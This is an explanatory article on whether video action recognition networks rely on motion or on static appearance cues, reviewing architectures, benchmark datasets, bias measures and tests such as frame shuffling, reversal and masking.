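# Whether action recognition networks rely on motion or on appearance, and how to test it

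## What motion and appearance are, and what it means to rely on one of them

Action recognition is the task of labelling what a person does in a video. A system takes a short clip, often about ten seconds long, and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as "playing guitar", "riding a horse" or "push-ups". Gesture recognition is the same task with a narrower list, mostly hand and arm movements such as a swipe or a thumbs-up. Nearly all current systems are neural networks. Engineers train them on thousands of labelled clips and score them by the share of new clips the networks label correctly.

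That score does not show what the network based its labels on. A clip of a violinist contains the movement of the bowing arm, but also a violin and perhaps a music stand and a concert hall, which are visible in any single frame. A network that responds to the bowing and one that responds to the violin can reach the same score on the same clips. Their results differ only on less typical clips, such as one of a mime bowing an invisible instrument. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) gives the example of a person who plays football near a swimming pool and is labelled "swimming".

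### Cues in one frame and cues between frames

An appearance cue, or static cue, is information about the action that a single frame contains, such as objects, background, clothing, body shape or pose. A motion cue, or dynamic cue, is information about the action that exists only in the change from frame to frame, such as the direction of a swipe or the speed of a bow arm. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, make the same distinction but prefer the words "static" and "dynamic". "Motion" is strictly too narrow, because a stationary flashing light changes over time although nothing moves. "Appearance" is too loose, because movement can also reveal an outline. A camouflaged object may have no visible contour in any frame but gain one as soon as it moves. Vision scientists use the term "form from motion" when a shape becomes visible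 only because its parts move together against their surroundings. Form from motion counts as a motion cue, even though it reveals a shape, because no single frame contains it.

A network has a static bias if it tends to decide from appearance cues when motion cues are also available. In *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) use "background bias" for decisions driven by the surroundings and "single-frame bias" for decisions that need only one frame. Erasing the background would not remove static bias, because the foreground also contains static cues, such as the violin in a player's hands (*Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations in the Background*, 2022). *TRoVe* (2025) describes how background features and objects also lead models that process images and text together into systematic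 errors when they classify actions from a sequence of frames.

Researchers usually represent motion by computing optical flow, a field of arrows that shows how far and in which direction each pixel moved between two frames. In *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) write $\mathbf{d}_t(u,v)$ for the arrow from the point $(u,v)$ in frame $t$ to its position in frame $t+1$. Each arrow has a horizontal and a vertical component, so a flow field can be stored as two greyscale images, one for each component, which an ordinary image network can take as input.

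The line between motion and appearance is not always clear, and pose is the hardest cue to classify. A frame of somebody hanging from a bar with bent arms strongly suggests pull-ups. The pose is by definition an appearance cue, even though the movement produces it. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026), which trained networks to identify basketball players by how they shoot, found that a single static pose supported recognition. Using the poses from all frames closed much of the remaining gap to full video models.

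A sequence of poses is even harder to classify. A jumping jack is arms down, arms up, arms down, and a program could recognise it by matching those poses in order without measuring any displacement. *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (Kumar and Giese, 2026) calls this form over time and lists it as one of the ways people may recognise a moving body, alongside motion features and a mixture of the two. Form over time counts as motion under the definition used here, because order exists only across frames. But showing that a model needs several frames doesn't show that it measures movement. Johansson's films of a few dots on the joints of a walking person are the classic evidence for recognition from motion, yet even there viewers could be using either the movement of the dots or the sequence of poses.

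Optical flow itself contains no colour or texture, but it does outline the moving body, because the arrows are long on a swinging arm and close to zero on the wall behind it. In *On the Integration of Optical Flow and Action Recognition*, Sevilla-Lara, Jampani and colleagues (2017) tested a network that labels clips from flow alone. It scored 86.9% on UCF101, a set of 101 actions where guessing gives about 1%. When they shuffled the flow fields within short blocks, accuracy fell only to 78.6%. When they shuffled the frames before computing the flow, so that the arrows no longer matched the real movement, accuracy was still 59.6%. Giving the videos false colours lowered the flow network's accuracy by less than three points, but lowered that of a network that works from ordinary frames from 85.4% to 34.2%. They conclude that flow helps mainly because it is unaffected by what things look like,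 and much less because it traces how they move.

The 59.6% figure probably overstates the role of shape. Flow between the first and fourth frames of a block still records a real displacement, though with the wrong timing and sometimes the wrong sign, so a push-up still appears as vertical movement after its frames are shuffled. Even so, a network that takes flow as input does not necessarily rely on motion. *VITATECS* (2023), a diagnostic dataset for video-language models, goes further and calls it infeasible to separate temporal from static information completely. It instead grades aspects of time, including direction, intensity and sequence, which it regards as separable from static information to different degrees.

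### Two clips that differ only in order

Two toy video clips show a motion cue in isolation. Each has three pixels in a row and lasts three frames. A bright dot moves from left to right in clip A and from right to left in clip B.

| Frame | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 |

The average frame is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) for both clips. The same problem arises if a program computes a description $g(I_t)$ of each frame, however elaborate, and then averages the three descriptions. Both clips contain the same three frames, so their averages are equal and the program must give them the same label.

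What separates them is a comparison between neighbouring pixels at neighbouring times:

$$R=\sum_{t}\sum_{x} I(x,t)\,I(x+1,t+1)$$

Each term is 1 only if a pixel is lit and the pixel to its right is lit one frame later. In clip A this happens twice, from frame 1 to frame 2 and from frame 2 to frame 3, so $R=2$. In clip B it never happens, so $R=0$. The mirror-image sum, which uses the pixel to the left instead, is 0 for clip A and 2 for clip B.

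Even in this bare example, the first frame reveals the direction of motion. Clip A starts with 100 and clip B starts with 001, so a program that always receives only the first frame can get every clip right. A program that receives one frame picked at random can do no better than 50%. The first frame can also reveal the direction of a real gesture, since a hand that is about to swipe left tends to start on the right. Whether "Which way did it move?" is a question about pure motion therefore depends on how people filmed and cut the clips. A program could also solve the example using form over time, by recording "left, middle, right" as three snapshots in order.

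### How each kind of network could use motion

The simplest video network runs an image classifier on each frame and pools the results, so it is a program of the $g(I_t)$ kind. Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, note that such a model cannot tell opening a door from closing it. Adding an LSTM, a layer that carries a memory from one frame to the next, lets the order of the frames affect the output. But the LSTM works on the finished description of each frame, and Carreira and Zisserman suspect that fine, low-level movement is already lost by then.

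Simonyan and Zisserman's two-stream network receives motion as a precomputed input. One branch takes a single frame, and the other takes the flow of several consecutive frames, stacked as image channels, so that $L$ flow fields make $2L$ channels. In the toy example, the flow would be +1 at the dot in clip A and −1 at the dot in clip B, so the second branch could easily tell the clips apart. Each branch scores the actions separately, and the network combines the scores only at the end, by averaging or with a small additional classifier. Ben-Yosef, Kreiman and Ullman object in *Minimal videos* that human vision already uses motion at an early stage, for instance to separate a figure from its background. A more practical difficulty in finding out what the network relies on is that a correct label from the combined network may be due to either branch.

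A 3D convolutional network does not use flow. It slides small filters over the video, much as an image network slides square filters over a picture, but its filters also extend over several frames. Such a filter can do what $R$ does. For example, the network can add the values of a pixel and the pixel to its right one frame later, subtract 1, and set negative results to zero, all of which are standard operations in these networks. The result is 1 if both pixels are lit and 0 otherwise. Summing these results over the clip gives 2 for A and 0 for B.

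Training may not produce such filters. Carreira and Zisserman built I3D, one of the most used 3D networks, by inflating an image network. They copied each image filter $N$ times along the time axis and divided its weights by $N$, so that a video of one repeated picture gives the same response as the picture itself. A freshly inflated filter therefore responds only to the average of its $N$ frames, and with $N=3$ it cannot separate clip A from clip B. To do so, the copies must become different during training on video, which need not happen if the objects are enough to predict the label. On Kinetics, a large set of YouTube clips, I3D reached 71.1% accuracy from frames, 63.4% from flow and 74.2% from both. The frame network had evidently missed some of the information in flow, although averaging two networks often brings a small gain by itself.

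*SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a network with two pathways that sample frames at different rates. The design is based on the observation that waving hands remain hands throughout the wave, so a network can update its information about what is in the scene slowly, but needs densely sampled frames to capture the wave itself. In a typical version, the slow pathway takes one frame in 16, about two per second. The fast pathway takes eight times as many frames but has only an eighth of the channels, which leaves it little capacity for spatial detail. Side connections feed the fast pathway's results into the slow one. The network doesn't use optical flow. The paper describes motion as orientation in space-time, like the diagonal that the dot draws in the toy table, which, read from top to bottom, slants one way in clip A and the other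 way in clip B.

A video transformer cuts the clip into patches and relates them across space and time through attention, a learned weighting of how relevant each patch is to the others. Attention alone ignores order, so designers add a code for position and time to each patch. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) is a recent video transformer whose training needs no action labels.

Multimodal language models combine a visual encoder with a text generator to answer questions about a video. If the encoder handles each frame separately, the language model can only use motion by comparing descriptions of individual frames. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) instead connects a language model to a video encoder and trains it on questions about, among other things, how fast a clip plays. On six test sets that each changed one factor from training, its models averaged about 95%, while openly available models averaged between 43.5%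 and 55.5%. When each clip was replaced by its middle frame, repeated, the V-JEPA-LM models dropped to about 38%, so the open models did only somewhat better with motion than the V-JEPA-LM models did without it.

### The datasets that recur

The survey *Video Understanding by Design* (2025) argues that the properties of datasets have driven how these architectures evolved. The same few datasets appear in almost every experiment on motion and appearance.

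- UCF101 has 13,320 clips of 101 actions, from push-ups to violin playing.
- Kinetics has 400 actions in its original form, with at least 400 clips of each, every one from a different YouTube video; later editions have 600 and 700 actions.
- Something-Something shows people handling everyday things, and its labels leave the thing unnamed, as in "pushing something from left to right".
- Jester consists of hand gestures made in front of a camera.
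- Diving48 asks for the type of competitive dive, out of 48, so the pool and the swimsuit give little away.

*V-JEPA 2* treats Something-Something, Jester and Diving48 as motion tasks, which need several frames. It contrasts them with tasks that a network can generally solve from a single frame, even when the labels are names of actions. Kowal and colleagues dispute that Diving48 is a motion task. Recent networks do well on all three. *MV-JEPA* (2026) reports that the large version of V-JEPA 2 scores 73.7% on the second edition of Something-Something, 83.3% on Diving48 and 96.8% on Jester. How well such scores measure the use of motion depends on how many appearance cues the clips contain.

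### What a dataset offers, what a model uses, what an architecture can learn

"Do action recognition networks rely on appearance?" combines three questions: whether a dataset offers a cue that predicts the label, whether a particular trained model uses that cue, and whether an architecture can learn to use it given suitable training. A good deal of disagreement in the literature comes from answering one of these questions with evidence about another. The most common tests differ in which of them they address.

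| Test | Training material | Test material | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame baseline | One frame per clip | One frame per clip | Whether the dataset offers appearance cues |
| Zero-shot test | Ordinary videos only | Altered videos | Whether the trained model uses the cues that the alteration leaves intact |
| Retrained test | Altered videos as well, or instead | Altered videos | Whether the architecture can learn from those cues |

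Ilic, Pock and Wildes (2022), in *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, provide a typical single-frame baseline. They trained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on single frames of UCF101, and it labelled 65.6% of them correctly. So UCF101 contains many appearance cues, and 65.6% is a lower bound on the accuracy they allow, since a stronger image classifier might do better. If a video network scores 82.9% on the same dataset, the 17-point difference does not measure the contribution of motion. The video network may also use motion to recognise clips that can be identified from a single frame, and its extra points may come from seeing more frames, one of which shows the decisive object. *Only Time Can Tell* (2019) instead looks for classes that cannot be recognised without temporal information. The ranking of video models changed on those classes, so the usual rankings partly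 reflect which categories a dataset contains.

To find out which cues a trained model uses, one has to alter them. *REPAIR* (2019) resampled datasets so that features from a still-image network predicted the labels less well, then measured a video model's dependence on static features by how much its accuracy dropped. All the networks it tested lost accuracy, but the more recent ones lost less. The measure is useful, but part of the drop may have other causes, because clips that are hard to label from a still may also be hard in other ways.

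Zero-shot tests alter the videos more drastically. Kumar and Giese used appearance-free videos, in which random noise follows the motion of a real clip but each frame alone looks random. They trained networks on ordinary clips of five exercises and then tested them on the noise versions, where guessing gives 20% accuracy. The accuracy of MViTv2, a video transformer, fell from 100% to 26.8%, and that of SlowFast fell from 90.9% to 30.5%. People with no practice on noise videos scored 84%.

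These networks may have learned the look of push-ups and nothing about the movement, but a zero-shot failure does not establish this, because the altered video is also unlike anything in their training data. Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes a Video a Video*, measured how large this second effect can be. When they replaced each UCF101 clip with one repeated frame, the accuracy of C3D, an early 3D network, dropped from 79% to 54%. They then generated plausible movement from the still frame, with no information about the real movement, and used the network's own confidence to choose the starting frame. This shrank the gap from 25 points to 6, and on Kinetics from about 15 to 5. Most of the loss had come from unfamiliar input and badly chosen frames rather than from the missing motion. A zero-shot success is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure, because a network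 that labels noise videos correctly without training on them must have learned something from ordinary clips that still works without appearance.

Retraining a network on noise videos removes the unfamiliarity, but it tests whether the network can learn from motion, not whether it normally does. After Ilic and colleagues trained SlowFast on noise videos, it reached 70.2% on the same five actions. It can therefore learn these actions from motion, though it may not do so when trained in the usual way. The 40-point gap between this result and Kumar and Giese's 30.5% doesn't cleanly measure the effect of retraining, because the two groups started from different pretrained weights and followed different training schedules. A poor result after retraining is harder to interpret. MViT, the predecessor of MViTv2, got 39.8% on the noise version of all 101 actions, where guessing would get 1%, but only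 22.2% after further training on the five. An architecture that can sort 101 kinds of moving noise should be able to sort five, so the low score must come from some part of the training.

The same architecture can rely on motion or on appearance, depending on what it is trained to predict. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* trained one family of video models on full-appearance clips of basketball shots. Heat maps of influential pixels highlighted the rising arm and the release of the ball when the task was to tell three-pointers from free throws, but the player's static appearance when the task was to identify the shooter. Heat maps are weak evidence about what a network computes, but the result fits the distinction between relying on motion and relying on appearance. Reliance on appearance is a property of a trained model and its task, so a claim such as "3D networks rely on appearance"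 is incomplete unless it specifies the training data and the task.

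## How much of the benchmarks can be solved without motion

A ResNet50 reached 65.6% accuracy on UCF101 from single frames, but its accuracy varied widely between groups of actions. The dataset divides into human-object interaction, body motion, playing instruments, sports and human-human interaction. Ilic and colleagues split the result by group and found that only body motion had at least five classes that the classifier got right less than a quarter of the time. Human-object interaction had a few such classes, while accuracy in sports and human-human interaction was generally higher. The background probably helps more with sports, because few sports share a playing field, while people can do lunges and jumping jacks in the same living room.

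Ilic and colleagues therefore took the five exercises for their noise videos from the body motion group. They trained the classifier further on that group, excluded any class on which it still scored below 50%, and picked the five classes it confused most with one another. So even for these five, a still frame contains a good deal of information about which exercise it shows.

Networks can score higher than 65.6% using only stills. *RESOUND* (Li, Li and Vasconcelos, 2018) cites a network that scored 85.1% on UCF101 with three frames per clip and no optical flow. Some of the extra 20 or so points may come from a better network and some from having three chances to catch an informative frame, neither of which requires motion.

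### Scenes with the people left out

In *Predicting Actions from Static Scenes*, Vu, Olsson and colleagues (2014) tested whether a photograph of a place is enough to predict what people do there. They used 7,940 photographs of 397 kinds of place, and most of the photographs had no people in them. They asked online workers what one would usually do in each place and trained image classifiers to predict the answers. Average precision is 100% if a classifier ranks every photograph that fits an action above every one that doesn't. The classifiers averaged 61.0% over 38 outdoor actions, where chance is 6.3%, and 52.1% over 23 indoor actions, where chance is 4.2%. A simple text classifier could also predict the place from the actions. Given the words in seven workers' answers, it picked the right kind of place out of 397 in 55.9% of cases.

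These classifiers predicted what people expect to happen in a place, which is not always what happens there. For example, the system identified the Seine as a place to swim in Paris, though hardly anybody swam there. Video labels record what people did, so the result shows a strong link between scenes and actions in general but does not measure accuracy on any video benchmark.

He, Shirakabe and colleagues (2016), in *Human Action Recognition without Human*, blacked out the centre of every frame in UCF101 videos, where the person usually is. A two-stream network that scored 84.3% on the unmasked videos still labelled 47.4% of the clips correctly. When only the centre was visible, it scored 56.9%.

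The 47.4% is probably lower than the accuracy a network could reach from the surroundings, because He and colleagues did not retrain theirs, and it had never seen a black block in the middle of a frame. But the block did not follow the person's outline, so a visible arm or leg could have raised the score. The surroundings also contain motion. The network got 26.8% from the optical flow around the block alone, though some of this may come from camera movement, as when a camera follows a skier and the whole slope moves across the frame. The frame branch alone got 45.3%, so most of the information outside the block was still static.

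Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) avoided the problem of unfamiliar input by retraining a model on Kinetics with all the people masked out. In the training frames they print, the context is still enough to guess "parasailing" and "driving tractor".

### A measure of how much a dataset gives away

Raw accuracies are hard to compare between datasets, since 65% means little with two classes and a lot with a hundred. Li and colleagues proposed a measure that takes chance into account. They call it representation bias, where a representation is a kind of information that a program extracts from the video, such as optical flow or the objects in single frames. For a dataset $D$ and a representation $\phi$, the bias is

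$$B(D,\phi)=\log\frac{M(D,\phi)}{M_{\mathrm{rnd}}}$$

Here $M(D,\phi)$ is the best accuracy any algorithm can reach on $D$ using only the representation $\phi$, and $M_{\mathrm{rnd}}$ is the accuracy of random guessing. A bias of zero means the representation is useless for predicting the labels.

For the single-frame baseline on UCF101, $M$ is 0.656 and $M_{\mathrm{rnd}}$ is 1/101, so their ratio is 66.3 and its natural logarithm is 4.19. Perfect accuracy on the 101 classes would give the maximum, $\ln 101 = 4.62$. Because $M$ is defined as a maximum over all algorithms, 4.19 is only a lower bound, and the 85.1% accuracy from three frames raises it to 4.45. Li and colleagues do not give the base of their logarithm, but their value of 4.33 for objects in UCF101 would be impossible in base 10, where the maximum is 2.0, and would mean an accuracy of only 20% in base 2.

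They measured three such biases, for objects, scenes and people. For each bias, they froze a ResNet50 trained on still images (of objects, for the object bias) and trained a linear classifier to predict the action from its output. They averaged the classifier's scores over 25 frames of each test clip. The table gives the object bias for six of their eight datasets. The last two columns are calculated from the formula, using the natural logarithm.

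| Dataset | Classes | Object bias | Highest possible bias | Accuracy implied by the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 6 | 1.47 | 1.79 | 72% |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 3.16 | 3.93 | 46% |
| UCF101 | 101 | 4.33 | 4.62 | 75% |
| ActivityNet | 200 | 3.69 | 5.30 | 20% |
| Kinetics | 400 | 4.51 | 5.99 | 23% |
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.48 | 3.87 | 9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that Kinetics, the largest dataset, is also the most biased, and that Diving48 is about as biased as KTH, a small early dataset filmed under controlled conditions. Both conclusions follow from their logarithmic measure, but they are misleading about the datasets. The object classifier gets 72% of KTH clips right but only 9% of Diving48 clips. On Kinetics, its accuracy is 91 times chance, but it still gets about three clips in four wrong. Because the measure grows with the number of classes, it is safest for comparing datasets with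 similar numbers of classes, such as HMDB51 and Diving48.

Li and colleagues compare a biased dataset to a bag of bent coins that land heads 30% of the time. Tossing them many times gives a precise estimate of 0.3, which is wrong for coins in general. Similarly, adding more clips from the same source will not remove a link between pianos and the label "playing piano". If no other class contains a piano, a network can recognize this class by detecting the piano, without using motion.

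### How Li and colleagues built Diving48

Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of information: static cues, short-term motion between neighbouring frames, and the arrangement of movements over a longer time. The triple jump and the long jump both consist of running and jumping in a stadium, so only the third level separates them. Li and colleagues chose competitive diving to study that level because they needed actions that can't be identified from objects, scenes or people's appearance.

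Diving48 has 18,404 clips of dives in 48 classes, and 2,337 of the clips are for testing. The rules of diving define each dive by its take-off, somersaults, twists and body position in flight, so two classes may differ only in the number of somersaults. All the clips show a board, a pool and spectators, and the divers look much alike.

Early results on Diving48 were low. C3D, an early 3D network, scored 11.5% with 8 frames at a time, 16.4% with 16, 21.0% with 32 and 27.6% with 64. Li and colleagues take the improvement as confirmation that the dataset requires more than short-term motion. But the clips average 160 frames, so an 8-frame window may miss the twist, and a longer window also shows more poses. A network given ordinary frames without optical flow reached 16.8%, eight times chance.

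Pose is the static cue most likely to reveal the class of a dive without motion. Many classes are defined partly by whether the diver is tucked or piked, which one well-chosen frame can show. None of the three biases measures pose specifically, because the networks used to compute them had learned to recognize objects, scenes and attributes of people. The dataset could therefore have a low bias for these three and a larger one for pose.

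The split into training and test clips is also open to dispute. Li and colleagues put clips from each competition in both parts, to avoid a bias towards particular competitions. *Recur, Attend or Convolve?* (2021) argues that this increases the risk of bias, because networks never have to recognise a dive at an unseen site. If one event featured mostly difficult dives, a network could use its pool as a clue to the label. By then the best networks had reached up to 80%, and this progress could reflect better use of motion, pose or the pool.

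### Sorting actions by what people see in shuffled frames

Diving48 starts from a guess about which actions need motion. *Only Time Can Tell* tested this with people, class by class, for Kinetics and Something-Something. It showed viewers the frames of a clip in random order and checked whether they still recognised the action. Showing a single frame would have removed some of the appearance cues along with the motion. Testing a network instead of people would have been less reliable, because its failure on a class might only reflect its own weaknesses.

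Playing shuffled frames does not work, because viewers see random, jerky movement, which they find unpleasant. The experimenters instead showed the frames alternately on the left and right halves of the screen, with the other half black, so that each clip looked like a slide show. Twenty people watched 15 to 30 clips per class and chose each clip's label from 5 to 15 similar ones. For a barbecue clip, the alternatives were other kinds of cooking.

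A class counted as temporal if people recognised at least 70% of its intact clips and their accuracy was lower on the shuffled ones by more than 40 percentage points for Kinetics or 60 for Something-Something. The experimenters also added classes that viewers often confused with these, such as the opposite of an action. That gave 50 temporal classes, 32 of the 400 in Kinetics and 18 of the 174 in Something-Something. Ski jumping had the largest drop in Kinetics, 73 points, because viewers of the shuffled clips mistook it for other kinds of skiing. They also mistook playing cards for shuffling cards, and sneezing for yawning. For comparison, the experimenters randomly chose 50 static classes from those where shuffling made little difference, with the same split between the two datasets.

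The researchers then trained several networks and compared their accuracy on the temporal classes with their accuracy on the static classes. The gain in this table is the temporal accuracy minus the static accuracy.

| Network | Input | Gain on temporal classes (points) | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D (one frame at a time) | Frames | 1.1 | 41.1% |
| R2D | Flow | 8.7 | 26.9% |
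| I3D | Frames | 3.6 | 57.4% |
| I3D | Flow | 6.3 | 49.0% |
| R3D | Frames | 5.2 | 56.4% |
| R3D | Flow | 7.4 | 50.2% |
| R(2+1)D | Frames | 4.2 | 56.0% |
| R(2+1)D | Flow | 9.5 | 51.5% |

R3D and R(2+1)D are 3D networks, the second with separate filters for space and time. Every network gained more on the temporal classes from optical flow than from frames, and the 3D networks gained more from frames than R2D did. I3D had the best overall accuracy but the smallest gain of the three 3D networks. *Only Time Can Tell* attributes this to I3D's origin as an inflated image network. On frames, however, I3D's gain was only 0.6 to 1.6 points smaller than those of the other two, which is weak evidence for that explanation. The explanation also fits poorly with the paper's general description of its training, in which all models start from scratch.

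The first row is the most puzzling, because R2D handles each frame separately and should fail on classes that require the order of frames, yet it did about as well on them as on the static classes. The static classes may be harder for other reasons, or R2D may have learned appearance cues that viewers did not notice, such as the kind of slope where people film ski jumps. Either way, "temporal" here means that people need the order, and a network trained on thousands of examples may not need it.

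Training on temporal classes changed what a network learned. An R(2+1)D network trained on 40 temporal classes lost much more accuracy when its test frames were out of order than one trained on 40 static classes. It also transferred better to ten unseen temporal classes, and equally well to unseen static ones.

### Why taking motion away costs too much

Huang and colleagues show that removing motion naively can make it seem much more important than it is. C3D lost 25 points of accuracy when tested on repeated UCF101 frames, but most of that loss was due to unfamiliar input and badly chosen frames, and they recovered it in two steps by correcting for these problems.

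Huang and colleagues first trained a second network to generate the fifteen missing frames from the one that remained. The training used no action labels. The generated frames had to reproduce C3D's internal responses to the real clip, but they did not have to look realistic. This generator alone cut the accuracy loss to 9 points, and selecting the frame that gave C3D's most confident prediction cut it to 6. Huang and colleagues treat this figure, and the corresponding 5 points on Kinetics, as upper limits on what motion contributes.

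The loss again varied widely between classes. It was below one point for about 40% of the classes in UCF101 and 35% in Kinetics, with "walking with dog" among the least affected. Push-ups lost the most in UCF101, even after the two steps had recovered 25 points for that class.

The upper limits, including the 6 points, apply only to the contribution of motion that appearance does not already predict. The generator had learned from many real clips how things usually move, so it could make a body in a push-up position go up and down. C3D may have responded to that movement, even though it could be guessed from the still. A network could therefore rely heavily on motion detectors and still lose very little in this test.

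The way the frame is chosen also makes the result less certain. When Huang and colleagues used the correct label to choose which frame to keep, C3D scored 11 points higher than it did on the real Kinetics clips, although they could see nothing special in the chosen frames. They suspect an effect similar to adversarial examples, which are inputs that lead a network to an answer for no visible reason. Choosing by confidence is less prone to this because it doesn't use the label.

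### Gestures and other actions with an opposite

Opposite pairs of labels limit how accurate a model can be from still frames alone. In Jester, a swipe to the left and a swipe to the right can show the same hand in the same positions, in reverse order. A program that averages its descriptions of the frames, like the one in the toy example of the dot, can do no better than 50% when the two clips are exact reversals of each other. The background doesn't help either if the same people perform both gestures in front of the same camera.

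Real pairs of opposite gestures are rarely perfect mirrors, since a hand may pause where a swipe ends. Some gestures, such as a thumbs-up, are poses that a model can recognize from one clear frame. The overall score on a gesture dataset mixes these cases, so the errors within opposite pairs are a better guide to whether a model detects direction.

Something-Something contains pairs of actions that differ in how they end. *Adaptive Recursive Circle Framework for Fine-grained Action Recognition* (2021) gives the example of throwing something and pretending to throw it, which look alike until the hand either releases the object or draws back with it. A random frame would often fail to distinguish the two, but the last frame might show the object still in the hand. Opening and closing a door also differ in their end states, which are visible in a still. The accuracy of a single-frame baseline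 on such classes therefore depends heavily on which frame the classifier gets. End states may also explain why viewers in *Only Time Can Tell* could identify many Something-Something classes from shuffled frames, although the dataset's designers had tried to break the link between objects and actions.

### Questions about videos

Researchers usually test multimodal language models by asking them questions about a clip. This adds another shortcut, since a model may be able to infer the answer from the wording of the question and the options without using any frames. A full set of baselines therefore includes the text alone, one frame, the shuffled frames and the intact video.

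*Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (2022) describes a model that was trained on one frame per video and combined several frames only at test time. With enough pretraining data, the model did surprisingly well at finding videos from a description and answering questions about them. The paper concludes that existing benchmarks favoured static objects and scenes, and it proposes two new tasks that require information from more than one moment.

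*Lost in Time* (2024) found the same fault in later benchmarks and introduced TVBench as a remedy. On TVBench, models that saw only the text or only an image scored close to chance, as did several video models that were then among the best, including ST-LLM. Two stronger video models, Gemini and Tarsier, scored well above chance, so the test is not simply too hard. Shuffling or reversing the frames lowered their accuracy significantly, so frame order mattered for at least these two models.

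*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) separates two quantities that such comparisons tend to merge. The multiframe gain is accuracy on the full video minus accuracy on a single frame. The order gain is accuracy on the full video minus accuracy on shuffled frames. Suppose a model scores 70% on full videos, 66% on shuffled frames and 50% on one frame. Its multiframe gain is 20 points and its order gain is 4, so the other 16 points come from seeing more frames, in any order.

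These models often receive each frame's time as text just before the frame, which complicates shuffling. If shuffled frames keep their timestamps, a model could recover the original order from them, and the measured order gain would be too small. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* therefore manipulates timestamps and frames independently. It keeps the timestamp on single frames because a lone frame without one is unfamiliar input for some models, much as a repeated frame was for C3D.

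The most recent single-frame scores are about 38% on the six test sets of *V-JEPA-LM*, where guessing gives 33.3%. By the measure in *RESOUND*, this is a bias of about 0.13 out of a possible 1.10, compared with at least 4.19 out of 4.62 for single frames on UCF101. The true bias of the *V-JEPA-LM* test sets may be higher, because the models were not trained on repeated frames.

*V-JEPA-LM* also reports that two public benchmarks share source videos with its models' training data. The overlap affected 57 of the 2,525 questions in TVBench (2.3%) and 60 of the 4,000 in MVBench, an older benchmark. That is too little to explain a high score, but a model that has already seen a video might recognise it from one frame, and shuffling the frames would not reveal this.

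### Cues that suffice and cues that a model uses

Appearance is enough to label about two thirds of the UCF101 clips, but a network given the full clips may still rely on motion. Testing it on clips where appearance and motion disagree, for example after a change of background, can show which one it uses. Weinzaepfel and Rogez found that 3D networks labelled a video shot on a soccer field "shooting goal (soccer)", regardless of what the person in it was doing. The networks were evidently relying on the field, at least for that clip.

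Low baselines also don't show that a benchmark requires measuring motion. If a single frame is useless and frame order matters, as on TVBench, a successful model must combine information across time. But it may do so by using changes in form over time, without measuring displacement.

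## Tests that alter ordinary videos

Researchers can alter an ordinary video by rearranging its frames, removing the person or replacing the background, and then check whether a trained network's label changes. They can also look for clips of people miming an action without its usual object. Most of these tests are zero-shot, so a network may also fail because a clip is unfamiliar.

### Gestures played backwards

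A shuffled or frozen swipe has no correct label, so experimenters can only measure how far accuracy drops. When a clip of somebody swiping left is reversed, the hand moves right and the correct label becomes "swipe right", so a network that uses the order of the frames should change its label to match. A network that still outputs "swipe left" must be using something that reversal doesn't change, such as the set of hand positions. A third label, such as "thumbs up", is harder to interpret, because the new order changed the network's output, but not to the correct label.

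Price and Damen (2019), in *Retro-Actions*, worked out what reversal should do to every class in Jester and Something-Something.

| Dataset | Label stays the same | Label becomes its opposite | Looks natural, but the dataset has no label for it | Looks unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jester (27 classes) | 8 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Something-Something (174 classes) | 34 | 32 | 28 | 80 |

Dropping something is one of the 80 unnatural cases, since in reverse the object would rise from the floor by itself. To check the others, Price and Damen showed 257 people a forward clip next to a reversed one and asked which was the better example of the action, without mentioning reversal. Only two classes, both in Something-Something, fell more than three standard deviations from an even split. This threshold is generous, since a class with 200 comparisons would stay within it even if people preferred the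 forward clip 60% of the time.

They then trained a temporal relation network on forward clips only. This network describes eight frames separately and combines the descriptions in order. They tested whether its labels for reversed clips could identify which classes are opposites. For each pair of classes, they reversed the clips that the network had labelled correctly, then multiplied the share of first-class clips that received the second label by the share of second-class clips that received the first. On Jester they required a product of at least 0.8, so each share had to be at least 80%. The method found all 14 classes with an opposite and all 8 that keep their label, with one false match. So a network trained in the ordinary way was using frame order to tell these gestures apart.

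The evidence from Something-Something is weaker. The best threshold there was 0.06, which two classes can pass when only a quarter of the clips switch in each direction. Even at that threshold, the method produced 69 false matches. Price and Damen blame the network's low accuracy (49%) and overlapping labels, such as "putting something next to something" and "moving something closer to something".

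Price and Damen later found a programming error that had fed the image network several moments of the clip stacked together, in place of the colours of one frame. The error raised accuracy on Something-Something from 45.0% to 49.5%, probably because it gave the image network direct access to movement. Without the error, the full network would be expected to recognise form over time and not displacement, because it compares separate descriptions of frames. A reversal test can't show whether a network uses order by comparing frame descriptions or by detecting movement directly.

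A reversed clip is also an imperfect substitute for a real clip of the opposite action, even if it looks natural to people. Price and Damen removed all real examples of 16 Something-Something classes from the training set and replaced them with reversed clips of their opposites. Accuracy on those classes was 30.9%, compared with 62.0% after normal training. For example, the network confused "turning the camera upwards" with "turning the camera downwards". Price and Damen suspect it was using motion blur within single frames, but that can't be the whole explanation, since both labels came with the same blur during training.

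### Order tests on newer models

Whether shuffling frames lowers accuracy depends heavily on the dataset. Price and Damen cite an earlier test in which shuffling made no difference to a temporal relation network's accuracy on UCF101 but clearly lowered it on Something-Something. If shuffling doesn't lower accuracy, the model may be ignoring frame order, or the dataset may not require it.

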